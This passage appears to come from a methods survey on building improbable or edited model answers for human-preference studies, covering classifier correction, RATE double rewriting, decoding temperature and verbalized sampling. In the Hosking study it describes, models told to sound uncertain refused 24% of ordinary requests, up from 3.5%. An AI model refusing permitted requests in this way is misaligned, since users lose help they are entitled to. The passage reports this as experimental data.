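Researchers usually have a classifier, often another language model, decide which condolences count as religious, rather than read all 3,000 themselves. When religious replies are rare, even a good classifier can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose 3 of 3,000 replies are religious, and the classifier finds all of them but also flags 1% of the others. It flags about 33 replies in total, which gives an estimated rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. If the policy never gave a religious reply, the classifier would still flag about 30.

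An error rate of 1% is also optimistic for many attributes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had a language model judge whether answers were acceptable, and it agreed with human labels 80.9% of the time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, and it was right 79% of the time on one test set and 88% on another. Religious language should be easier to detect than acceptability or sameness of meaning, but warmth or condescension may not be.

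Researchers can correct for such errors statistically. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set that both people and the classifier have labelled. This set gives the classifier's sensitivity s, the share of true cases it finds, and its false-positive rate f. The corrected estimate is

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

This works well for common kinds of answer, but at 0.1% the calibration set is too small to estimate f precisely enough. If the classifier wrongly flags 5 of 500 non-religious replies, the estimated f is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%. If it flags 1.1% of the samples, the corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero to 0.7%.

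It is better for people to read every flagged answer. Checking 33 answers takes perhaps half an hour and removes all the false positives except those the readers misjudge. Since people will check the flagged answers, the researcher can set the classifier to flag anything remotely religious, so that it misses fewer religious answers.

Reading the replies the classifier flagged doesn't show which ones it missed, and reading a sample of the replies it rejected hardly helps. Finding no religious replies among 300 rejected ones only shows that at most 1% are religious, which is ten times the 0.1% rate in question. The researcher should instead run the classifier on replies already known to be religious, including subtle ones. If it finds 80% of them, zero confirmed hits in 3,000 samples puts the upper bound on the rate of religious replies at about 0.125%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if the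 classifier found them all.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting whether a figure is raw or corrected, the size of the calibration set, the classifier's error rates and the sources of randomness the interval covers. It also warns against assuming that a classifier has the same error rates on different models' answers, which matters when a study compares the policy with the model that supplied its options.

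### Closed models, and answers that are easy to get by asking

Many commercial models don't give users log-likelihoods for text they choose. Scoring the option with an open model is a poor substitute because the result describes the open model's distribution, though it may help to spot clumsy wording. Sampling and counting requires only the model's answers. At 200 tokens each, 3,000 answers come to 600,000 tokens per prompt, which is affordable for a few dozen prompts. Dorman and colleagues note that the basic version of their more efficient method also needs only completions. It repeatedly cuts a completion at some point and has the model write a new ending, so the interface must be able to continue a partial answer. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so researchers should record the sampling dates and collect raters' choices soon afterwards.

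Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose a similar problem even when their weights are public, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it, which changes from sample to sample. A probability computed without the reasoning doesn't reflect how people use the model, so it is more trustworthy to sample from the model normally and count how often the answer appears.

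A model can almost never give an answer by default and still give it readily when prompted differently. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it answered "Valparaíso, Chile" in the vast majority of cases, though it could presumably list hundreds of other cities on request. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that asking a model for many answers in one prompt produces more varied answers than asking for one answer many times. A model that gives secular condolences by default may also write fluent religious ones for a user who mentions their church.

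An answer that the model gives only when explicitly asked for it still counts as outside the sampling distribution for the plain prompt, but a study shouldn't claim that the model *can't* produce it. Asking for the answer outright, perhaps 100 times, would show whether the model is unable to give it or just doesn't give it by default. This difference also matters for interpreting raters' reactions, because some raters may have requested such answers themselves and won't find them strange.

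### How narrow the usual output is

Recent measurements suggest that many sensible answers will pass these checks. Karouzos and colleagues took 16 samples per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks and measured how many effectively different meanings each set of 16 contained. The base model averaged about 3.4, and the fully trained versions that had learned from example answers and preference pairs averaged about 1.8. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly narrow range of values across 21 models.

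Variety of wording did not fall in the same way. In creative writing, one fully trained version used more varied phrasing than the base model (0.80 on one measure, up from 0.23), but its stories were more alike in meaning, with the average distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who skims 50 differently worded condolences could easily conclude that the policy covers a wide range, even though nearly all of them give the same advice, so the counts need a classifier that sorts responses by content.

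General measures of similarity can't replace that classifier, because a policy's answers can look alike overall and still differ on the attribute that a study is about. On prompts from PRISM, many of them about contested topics, answers from the version of Olmo trained to reason before answering had 78% less variety in meaning than the base model's. A separate test still found contradictions among its answers, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

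### What to report for each option

If a study publishes a short record for every constructed option, readers can judge the claim that the model would almost never give it. The entries below are invented examples for a religious condolence tested on an open model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Model version, sampling dates, full system prompt and user prompt, temperature 1.0, no truncation |
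| Log-likelihood | −142 over 180 tokens, or −0.79 per token |
| Rank among the policy's own answers | Lower per token than all 200 samples, which ranged from −0.52 to −0.24 |
| Least likely tokens | "faith" (−11.2) and "prayers" (−9.6), both in the second sentence |
| Definition of the kind | Any reply that offers faith, prayer or God as a comfort |
| Frequency | No confirmed cases in 3,000 samples, so at most about 0.1% |
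| Classifier | 34 hits, all rejected by two readers; found 96 of 100 known religious replies |
| When asked outright | 97 of 100 replies were religious |

For a closed model, the log-likelihood, rank and token entries would be blank, so the claim would depend on the frequency and the classifier check.

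## Making options by editing one attribute

A researcher can make a constructed option by taking an answer the policy often gives and changing one attribute. In a secular condolence, the edit might replace only "Your friends can help you through this" with "Your faith can help you through this." If raters treat the two versions differently, the religious framing is the likely reason, because the versions share their length, advice and tone. Two answers sampled separately would differ in many ways. But edits usually change other attributes too, especially when a language model makes them, because models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite.

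### Producing the two versions

The attribute has to make sense for the answers being edited. Religious framing fits a condolence, but it would be odd in instructions for resetting a router. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o switch texts between positive and negative sentiment. One text was a neutral question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the options had become "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The team then kept only data sets where the attribute was consistently well defined.

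The wording of the edit instruction determines what changes. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are different edits. "Make this religious" could produce a prayer, a Bible verse or a passing mention of church. A researcher who has already defined "religious" to count how often the policy gives such replies should use the same definition in the instruction. The instruction should also say what to leave alone. Reber and colleagues told the model to adjust the attribute but "change *nothing* else", and they recommend trying an instruction on a few answers, reading the results and revising the instruction. Early on, the model often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, so they added a line forbidding that.

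For a few dozen prompts, a person can make the edits by hand and preserve each answer's quirks. For thousands of prompts, a model is more practical. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to have a model rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

Someone then has to check the result. Readers who don't know which version is which can judge which is more religious, and a word-by-word comparison shows what else changed. The last step is to decide which versions raters will compare. If they compare the original with the edited version, their preferences can reflect the rewriter's habits as well as the attribute.

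### Why one rewrite is not enough

Reber and colleagues built RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to measure how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute when everything else stays the same. They compare three ways of estimating this effect.

The naive estimator is the average score of answers with the attribute minus the average score of answers without it. If warm answers also tend to be longer, the result mixes the effects of warmth and length, and collecting more data doesn't separate them.

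The single-rewrite estimator uses a model to switch the attribute in each answer, then compares the rewrite with the original. The two versions share a topic and most of their content, but the model may have changed more than the attribute.

The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE itself, has the model switch the attribute back again and compares the two rewrites with each other. If R is the reward model's score, y an original that lacks the attribute, y′ the rewrite that adds it and y″ the rewrite of y′ that removes it, then

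single-rewrite effect = R(y′) − R(y)

double-rewrite effect = R(y′) − R(y″).

When the original y has the attribute, y′ lacks it and y″ has it again, so the effects are R(y) − R(y′) and R(y″) − R(y′).

To see which estimator works, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They misspelled some of the words only in reviews that did. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to switch its first letter between vowel and consonant, and it also corrected the spelling without being asked. These are the scores for two of the reviews, with 30% of words misspelled.

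| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see smoe of…" (vowel, misspelled) | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| "My girlfriend once brought around…" (consonant, spelled correctly) | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

With a single rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the first review's score by 2 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a drop of that size turns an even chance of winning into a 12% chance. The whole effect comes from the spelling and disappears when both versions are spelled correctly. Across the two reviews, the naive estimate is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, the single-rewrite average is −1.0, and the double-rewrite average is −0.05.

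Rewriting the second review also changed its content. The first rewrite replaced "My girlfriend" with "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, and the second changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". Since both rewrites include the change from girlfriend to ex-girlfriend, its effect mostly cancels out when they are compared.

### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average under two assumptions.

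The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit. The rewriter may fix spelling, shorten sentences or add a cheerful opening, as long as it is as likely to do so when adding the attribute as when removing it. The side effects can vary from answer to answer.

The second assumption is additivity. The score must be the sum of one part that depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never touches, such as the topic, and another part that depends on the features that rewriting may change. Write a for the effect of the attribute and b(y) for what the changeable features contribute to the score of y. For an original without the attribute,

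R(y′) − R(y) = a + b(y′) − b(y)

R(y′) − R(y″) = a + b(y′) − b(y″).

In the first line, b(y) comes from text that the model never rewrote, so the difference may be far from zero. In the second line, both terms come from rewritten text, so they have the same average under the first assumption, and only a remains.

Reber and colleagues say the method works if these assumptions hold, but they don't claim that the assumptions usually do. One of their own samples breaks the first assumption. The original answer summarized a conversation about treating anxiety and scored 0.164. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. Asked to make that version more helpful, it replied "Certainly! Could you please provide more details…", which scored 0.040. The first rewrite had removed the information GPT-4o needed for the second. The double-rewrite estimate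 for this answer therefore suggests that helpfulness slightly lowers the score, whereas the single-rewrite estimate is a more believable gain of 0.117. Double rewriting works better for attributes that a model can remove and restore, such as a sentence about faith, than for attributes that depend on the detail in the original.

### What the experiments found

As Reber and colleagues misspelled more words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates for starting with a vowel became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

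In another test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because a review's length should hardly affect the classifier's output. They selected film reviews so that length and sentiment became more closely linked, from no link to a sample where every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the link grew stronger, the naive estimate rose steeply. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. The results were similar for the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model. The true effect was unknown but should have stayed constant as the team changed the mix of answers, and the double-rewrite estimate varied least.

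The choice of estimator also changed the conclusions about several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates for the effect of sentiment. One model was designed to correct biases in another, including a bias towards long answers. By RATE's estimate, it reduced the length bias less than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

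A researcher studying preferences could borrow the idea behind these tests by planting misspellings in only some of the originals. If the estimated effect of religious framing then changes, the side effects aren't cancelling out.

When the policy almost never produces an attribute, nearly all the original answers lack it, so the study can only measure the effect of adding it. Reber and colleagues found that this effect can differ substantially from the effect of removing the attribute from answers that have it. The researcher would have the model add religion to a secular condolence, then remove it again, and use those two rewrites as y₁ and y₀. The original condolence is not part of the comparison, but it is still useful for checking the rewriter.

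### Replacing the reward model with people

A reward model gives an answer the same score every time, but a person may choose differently when asked again. The study therefore needs many choices where RATE needs one score per answer. When choices are close to evenly split, the standard error of the log odds from n independent choices is about 2/√n. Estimating the effect to within 0.2, with 95% confidence, takes about 390 choices if raters compare y₁ directly with y₀, or about 1,540 if they compare each version with a common opponent (770 per version). The direct comparison needs fewer choices, but a common opponent hides the edit better, because many raters who see two texts that differ in only one respect will guess what the study is about.

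People may also notice the rewriting itself, since someone who has read 50 condolences by the same rewriter may come to recognise its openings and rhythm. If raters see only rewritten versions, this affects both kinds and can cancel out, as spelling did in the film reviews. But y″ has been through the rewriter twice and y′ only once, so any habit that builds up with each pass will not cancel. One of Reber and colleagues' examples is a condolence that began "I am sorry to hear that you are struggling with your grief" and scored 0.092. The first rewrite scored 0.097. The second, which should have undone the first, began "I'm really sorry to hear about the deep sadness you're going through" and scored 0.104.

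Researchers can measure the rewriter's side effects by asking raters to compare y with y″. Both are secular, so if the rewriter changed nothing else that raters care about, each should win about half the time. If y″ wins 65% of the time, two passes through the rewriter raise its log-odds of winning by ln(65/35), or about 0.62, which could easily be larger than the effect of the attribute.

Additivity is also less plausible for people. Raters might like a mention of faith in a plain, slightly clumsy note but find it insincere in polished prose. Double rewriting compares two polished versions, so its estimate would be correct for polished condolences but have the wrong sign for plain ones. Researchers could check for such a reversal by editing some condolences by hand in their original style and seeing whether raters respond to those edits in the same way.

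### The pull towards familiar phrasing

Rewriting can also affect whether an option stays outside the sampling distribution. In another of Reber and colleagues' examples, two rewrites changed a text's opening from "Guilt: a stone in my stomach" to "Guilt: a heavy feeling in my stomach", replacing an image with a common phrase. Reber and colleagues didn't measure the likelihood of the rewrites, but this example and the corrected spelling both suggest that rewriting makes text more predictable.

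This partly helps a study of rare content. Raters are less likely to be put off by the wording of a religious condolence if it is fluent and familiar, so their ratings better reflect what they think of the religion. But a rewriter may remove the rare content too. "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength" could become "Some people find comfort in their community or beliefs", which the policy may already say quite often. The researcher would then be comparing two ordinary answers. The researcher therefore has to run the log-likelihood and frequency checks on the final text that raters will see.

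Language models are a poor choice for making the edits in a study of rare *wording*, because they may make the wording more common. Editing by hand or by a fixed rule, such as moving every verb to the end of its clause, is safer.

### An early study with people

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive and how complex answers were, then asked people to judge them. They used five language models and three tasks: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering "how to" questions. They gave the model a hidden instruction to sound uncertain, to sound authoritative, to use simple words as if talking to a child, or to use long words and technical terms. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific made 7,200 judgements of 1,500 answers, including quality checks. Separate groups scored overall quality, marked errors, and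 rated assertiveness and complexity. For each type of error, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

The instructions had the intended effect on the ratings of assertiveness and complexity, and assertiveness changed how often the crowdworkers reported factual errors.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
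|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors. Hosking and colleagues conclude that people trust assertive answers more and check them less well. The researchers who marked the errors had also designed the study, and they concede that their judgements aren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between their figures and the crowdworkers' is about 20 points for authoritative answers, and it widens steadily from one row to the next. Complexity had little effect on the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors.

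An edit that leaves every fact in place can still change what raters believe about the facts. Similarly, a religious condolence might seem less professional even if its advice is word for word the same. This would be a real effect of the framing rather than a fault in the edit, but it affects how to interpret the results, because raters who reject the reply as unprofessional might accept the same words from a chaplain.

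Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or whether better answers seemed more assertive. One reason is that each hidden instruction produced a new answer rather than an edit of a fixed text, so the content changed along with the tone. Models told to sound uncertain refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and wrote shorter answers with fewer claims that could be wrong. Asked how to make sloe gin, one of the uncertain models offered to explain how to make regular gin. A rater could have marked that answer down for its content rather than its hesitant tone. Hosking and colleagues removed refusals before comparing error rates, but that step could have left in answers to a different question.

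In another of their experiments, raters saw some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. The raters rightly called these answers irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. Checking for specific errors also influenced the overall scores people gave afterwards. To check an edit, a study should therefore have one group confirm that the edited condolence is more religious and equally informative, and another group say which condolence they prefer.

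Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. More recent studies, including one by Reber and colleagues, have controlled the edits much more tightly, but they used reward models as the judges.

### Adding and removing

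In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name the behaviours a reward model favours, such as answering the question before giving context. They test each suggested behaviour on two answers to the same prompt. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. A suggestion passes fully if both happen. Depending on the models involved, 38% to 48% of the trained models' suggestions passed. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter would pass, because even a tiny change in the right direction counts.

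Testing both the addition and the removal of an attribute protects against some side effects of editing. Suppose religious framing raises the log odds that raters prefer an answer by 0.5, and the polish from any rewrite raises them by 0.8. Adding religion then raises the log odds by 1.3, and removing it raises them by 0.3, because the polish outweighs the loss. The removal test fails even though raters like the framing, but half the difference between the two changes is still 0.5, the correct effect. Testing both directions doesn't correct for side effects that reverse with the edit. If adding religion makes a condolence longer and removing it makes it shorter, raters who like long answers will pass both tests perfectly, whatever they think of religion. Replacing a sentence with one of similar length avoids this.

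A preference study could add religious content to the policy's secular condolences and remove it from religious condolences written by people. It should report how much each edit changes people's preferences, with uncertainty intervals, because a pass-or-fail result hides too much.

He and colleagues also have a useful way of keeping edits local. A model first decides whether each answer shows the behaviour and quotes up to five short phrases as evidence. The rewriter then focuses its edits on those phrases. Its instructions forbid it to correct mistakes or add facts when strengthening a behaviour, and allow it to decline if no small edit would do. In a test on 50 pairs of answers, two language models scored the edits for quality out of 10. For additions, this method scored barely higher than simply asking for the edit (9.60 against 9.38 from one judge, 9.49 against 9.44 from the other).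 For removals, the gain was larger (9.32 against 7.97 and 9.19 against 8.43). No people judged the edits, and one of the two judges was the model that had written them.

Even the published examples change more than the intended attribute. One edit to a poor answer about waves on land was supposed to add an invitation to specify the type of wave, but the invitation replaced an irrelevant question, "Are there water waves on the moon?" The score rose from −4.2 to −1.7, and removing that question may account for part of the increase.

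### Automatic checks

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used edits to find training examples in which a reward model's preference depends on presentation, and gave those examples less weight in training. They edited the preferred answer with fixed rules instead of a language model, for example by stripping out headings, bullet points and repeated sentences. An edit had to pass several checks:

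- It must not be empty or identical to the original.
- It must share enough tokens with the original, with a minimum overlap of 0.55 for ordinary answers, 0.75 for code and 0.85 for mathematics.
- In mathematics and code, it must keep every number.

These checks take almost no effort, and a preference study can run them on every option before anyone reads it. The thresholds would need adjusting, because Liu, Miao and colleagues wanted to change only the surface of a text, while a religious edit has to change some content. In a short condolence, one new sentence can be a third of the text. The researchers also admit that their edits may sometimes remove useful information or leave the targeted feature in place.

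Training on the edited answers too lowered average accuracy from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when these examples were given more weight. This training assumed that an edited version of the preferred answer would still be preferred. The drop in accuracy is a reason to collect new choices for edited answers instead of reusing the original ones.

If a language model checks the edits, it should not be the model that selected them. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, studied rewrites meant to make the framing of climate messages for different groups, such as men and women, more alike. One model rewrote the messages, another decided which rewrites to accept, and a third judged the results without information about how they were produced. Shrinking the gap on a word-based score of agency, certainty and command *increased* the average difference in framing that the third model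 measured. Similarly, a condolence edited until a classifier labels it religious may only have gained the words that trigger that label.

When no rewrite of a message was acceptable, Islam also kept the original text in the main analysis. A preference study can't treat an unedited secular condolence as religious, but it should report how many edits failed and for which prompts. If religion could be added smoothly only where the user had already mentioned a funeral, the result applies only to such prompts.

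### How edits go wrong

Automatic checks miss many failures because a small change in wording can greatly change the meaning. One of Reber and colleagues' samples lists what a criminal justice degree "is able to" provide. When asked for negative sentiment, the rewriter changed this to "is unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The edit would pass a word-overlap test, but it turned a plausible statement into a false one. The second rewrite restored both the truth and the positive tone, so the double-rewriting estimate includes the whole difference as an effect of sentiment.

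Drift can also add content. In another sample, the original reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". The rewriter was supposed only to make the reply more positive, but it explained the service instead of asking, and the second rewrite kept the explanation. A religious edit could similarly add a suggestion to call a priest, which is practical advice as well as religious framing. A reader can catch drift by listing the claims and recommendations in each version and comparing the lists.

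Contradictions arise when the rewriter changes one passage and leaves another that depended on it. One reviewer called a film the worst movie and gave it a 2, saying that only kindness had kept the score from being a 1. The positive version calls it the best movie and still gives it a 2. In a condolence, the edit might add "God has a plan for your mother" and leave a later sentence about there being no reason for such losses. Raters who reject that reply may be objecting to the inconsistency, so checkers have to read the whole answer. The rewriter may have to edit more than one place, though each extra edit could also change something other than the intended attribute.

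The opposite problem is an edit that hardly changes anything. GPT-4o was supposed to make a passage about Jesus and a woman at a well less helpful and then more helpful again, but all three versions scored exactly 0.15391, so it probably returned the text unchanged. A check for identical text catches this, but not a real edit that is too small to notice. He and colleagues illustrate a more assertive style by changing "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy". A person skimming two long answers may well overlook that one word, although a reward model processes every token.

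Raters who miss an edit choose as if at random, which shrinks the measured effect. If only 30% notice an edit that shifts their log odds of choosing that version by 1, the measured shift is 0.28. To check whether people notice the edit, the researcher can ask a separate group to read the versions at normal speed, mixed in with other answers, and say which is more religious. If they do no better than chance, the edit needs to be stronger. A stronger edit is also more likely to seem strange, so the researcher may have to try several strengths. A placebo edit that is just as improbable can help separate the effect of strangeness from the effect of religious content.

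## Making options by improbable decoding and by prompting

Besides editing an answer the policy already gives, a researcher can get unusual answers directly from the policy by changing how it picks tokens or what the prompt asks for. Changing how it picks tokens makes the text less predictable regardless of meaning, so any new ideas come with odd wording and mistakes. Changing the prompt can produce an unusual idea in ordinary sentences.

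### Raising the temperature

If a token has probability p_i at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature t is

p_i(t) = p_i^(1/t) / Σ_j p_j^(1/t),

where the sum covers every token that could come next. Suppose a condolence has reached "You may find comfort in your", and only three tokens could follow.

| Next token | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "friends" | 99.0% | 90% | 70.3% | 49.1% |
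| "faith" | 1.0% | 9% | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| "gravel" | 0.01% | 1% | 7.4% | 20.0% |

At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability (0.949, 0.3 and 0.1) and divides by their sum, 1.349. "Faith" becomes about 2.5 times as likely, but "gravel" becomes 7.4 times as likely, because the least likely tokens gain the most. This happens at every position, so a reply with 50 such choices would contain half a nonsense word on average at a temperature of 1 and nearly four at 2. A real vocabulary also has thousands of tokens like "gravel". Top-k truncation can exclude them, but it also excludes "faith" if it ranks outside the top k.

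In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested extreme temperatures on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They allowed only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step and sampled 128 answers per prompt. They then discarded every answer with a quality score below 95% of the average for ordinary samples, and measured variety among the rest with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains.

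| Setting | Variety in chat answers | Variety in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 |
| Temperature 3, top 10 tokens | 3.28 | 3.07 |
| Temperature 3, top 20 tokens | 3.46 | 0.44 |
| Temperature 5, top 10 tokens | 3.19 | 0.31 |
| Temperature 5, top 20 tokens | 2.15 | 0.03 |

Chat answers gained a little variety at a temperature of 3. Fiction scores were near zero, which suggests that almost no stories passed the quality bar, perhaps because a longer text has more chances to go wrong. Language models judged quality, so these results don't show how people would react. Geng and colleagues couldn't test Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5 at high temperatures, because neither model's interface lets users change the temperature when the model reasons before answering.

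### Keeping answers in a likelihood band

Instead of making every token less predictable, a researcher can choose how improbable the whole answer should be:

1. Sample many answers to the prompt, at an ordinary or slightly raised temperature.
2. Score each answer with the policy's own probabilities, at a temperature of 1 and without truncation.
3. Keep the answers whose average log-likelihood falls between two limits, such as −1.2 and −0.9 nats per token.
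4. Choose the options at random from those that remain.

This gives options of known improbability, but it can take many samples because the averages of long answers vary little. If one in 1,000 samples lands in the band, 30 options take about 30,000 samples. A higher temperature fills the band faster but introduces more errors.

The limits should be set separately for each prompt. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) used a related method to avoid text with too high a probability under the model. The method discarded every sample above a fixed log-likelihood, then kept each remaining sample with a probability that rose with its likelihood. The same limit removed almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others.

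### Forcing an unusual opening

A researcher can also write the first few words of an answer and let the model continue at its ordinary settings. The log-likelihood of the whole answer is then

log π(answer) = log π(opening) + log π(rest, given the opening).

If the opening "Your faith can carry you" has a log-likelihood of −15, any answer that begins with it is at least e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times less probable than all answers with other openings combined, even if every later word is as predictable as usual. Banayeeanzade and colleagues made their unusual but fluent stories this way. Because the improbability comes from the researcher's choice of opening, the rest of the text has no more errors than the model's usual output, provided the opening makes sense.

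The model may still return to its usual kind of answer, for example by continuing "Your faith can carry you" with "or whatever else gives you strength". Raters would also learn to recognise an opening used for every option, so a study needs several. Many commercial models don't let users write the start of an answer.

### How people rated unlikely text

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations written by a language model, chosen to cover a wide range of log-likelihoods. The raters saw the start of a text and scored each continuation on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Only about a quarter of 550 applicants passed the test required to become a rater.

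Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, then fell. The most probable continuations mostly repeated themselves. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were above that point, so for nearly all the text the model would normally write, less probable continuations were rated lower on average. One prompt was about a company that had changed its phone menu so that callers would send emails instead. A sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −86, compared with −23 for one that repeated the prompt and −229 for one that broke down into strings like "llallushoss@rahpx".

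In a second experiment, raters chose the better of two continuations with the same total log-likelihood, one sampled at a temperature of 1 and the other at one of various settings. They clearly preferred continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those sampled at 1, but the results for other settings were less clear. Two texts can therefore be equally improbable and differ in quality. For example, 30 tokens with a log-likelihood of −2 each add up to −60, and so do 29 tokens at −1.7 and one at −10.7. The first text might be slightly unusual throughout, and the second ordinary except for one jarring mistake.

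The main experiments used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which was not trained on instructions or preferences. It continued 20-word excerpts by exactly 30 tokens. A current model makes fewer errors and answers requests, so the turning point and the size of the effect would probably be different. Geng and colleagues' fiction results suggest that very high temperatures still ruin text from a recent model, but these results don't replace human ratings across the whole range of likelihoods.

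The study's methods are still useful. Raters often disagreed on how to label a single continuation but agreed more on which of two was better, which supports using comparisons. Before the main experiment, the team gave the same 150 tasks to two separate groups of raters to check that both groups' ratings led to the same conclusions.

### Why low likelihood is a blunt tool

An answer can have a low log-likelihood because of rare content, rare wording or plain errors, so pooling improbable answers can mislead. Suppose a researcher keeps 100 improbable condolences, of which 20 offer unusual comfort in good English and 80 are garbled. If raters choose the fluent ones over an ordinary reply 60% of the time and the garbled ones 10% of the time, the improbable replies win only 20% of comparisons. The researcher could wrongly conclude that people reject unusual condolences, even though the raters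 usually preferred the fluent ones to the ordinary reply.

Readers who don't know the results can sort the options into these three groups before any rater sees them. Removing the garbled options helps, but when only 20 in 100 are usable, the researcher has to generate five times as many as the test needs.

### Asking for unlikely answers

Prompting avoids much of this waste. The model writes the unusual answer at ordinary decoding settings, so each word tends to follow naturally from the last.

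*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes models' narrow output partly to raters' preference for familiar text. It proposes adding an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" to the request. To get less typical answers, the user can write "Generate five responses with probabilities below {threshold}", where {threshold} is a number such as 0.01.

The argument for prompting a model for several answers with probabilities starts from a model that always gives the same output to the same prompt. Such a model gives the same joke whenever it is asked for one. If it is asked for five jokes, it always gives the same list, but picking from that list at random gives each joke a 20% chance. If the model also gives a probability for each joke, the user can pick jokes at those rates, which might recover the variety the model had before preference training. The proof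 assumes these probabilities are accurate, so it shows only that this is possible.

In the main experiments, the team used 100 prompts for each task (poems, stories and jokes) and collected 30 answers per prompt. With the list and verbalized methods, each request produced five answers. An automatic score measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and 30 people per task rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

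| Task and measure | One answer per request | List of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, people (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, automatic score (%) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, people (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic score (%) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, people (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

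Verbalized sampling came first in every row, though for jokes a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain. People rated how similar the answers were, not which ones they liked, so the ratings show that the method produces options that differ from each other, but not that anyone wants them. A language model gave the poems an average quality score of 61.0, close to the 61.9 for one answer per request, but the score for stories dropped from 59.3 to 56.5. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering the probability limit in the prompt from 1 to 0.001 increased variety.

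Verbalized sampling suits a study of rare content because it can produce more varied stories in fluent English. Asked for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", the model repeatedly wrote about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

### Lists do about as well

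Later comparisons suggest that asking for several answers matters more than asking for their probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured the combined quality of all the distinct answers in a set, as a share of the best possible total. With 200 answers per open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 24.8% with a plain request for a list and 17.5% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 26.1% and 25.5%, respectively.

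Geng and colleagues also found that lists often did better than verbalized sampling and the other existing methods they tried. They suggest that their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the number of answers per list and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, compared with about 8 to 32 in earlier work. A researcher who needs only a few dozen options is closer to the original conditions, so it makes sense to try both prompts.

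When Liu, Xu and colleagues asked for a list of all possible answers, the answers were about a third as long as when they asked for one, and those later in the list were worse. If a preference study compared a short religious reply from a list with a full secular reply from the plain prompt, raters could prefer the secular one because it is longer. To avoid this, the researcher can ask for a list of *ideas* and then have the model write each reply separately, or take both replies from lists.

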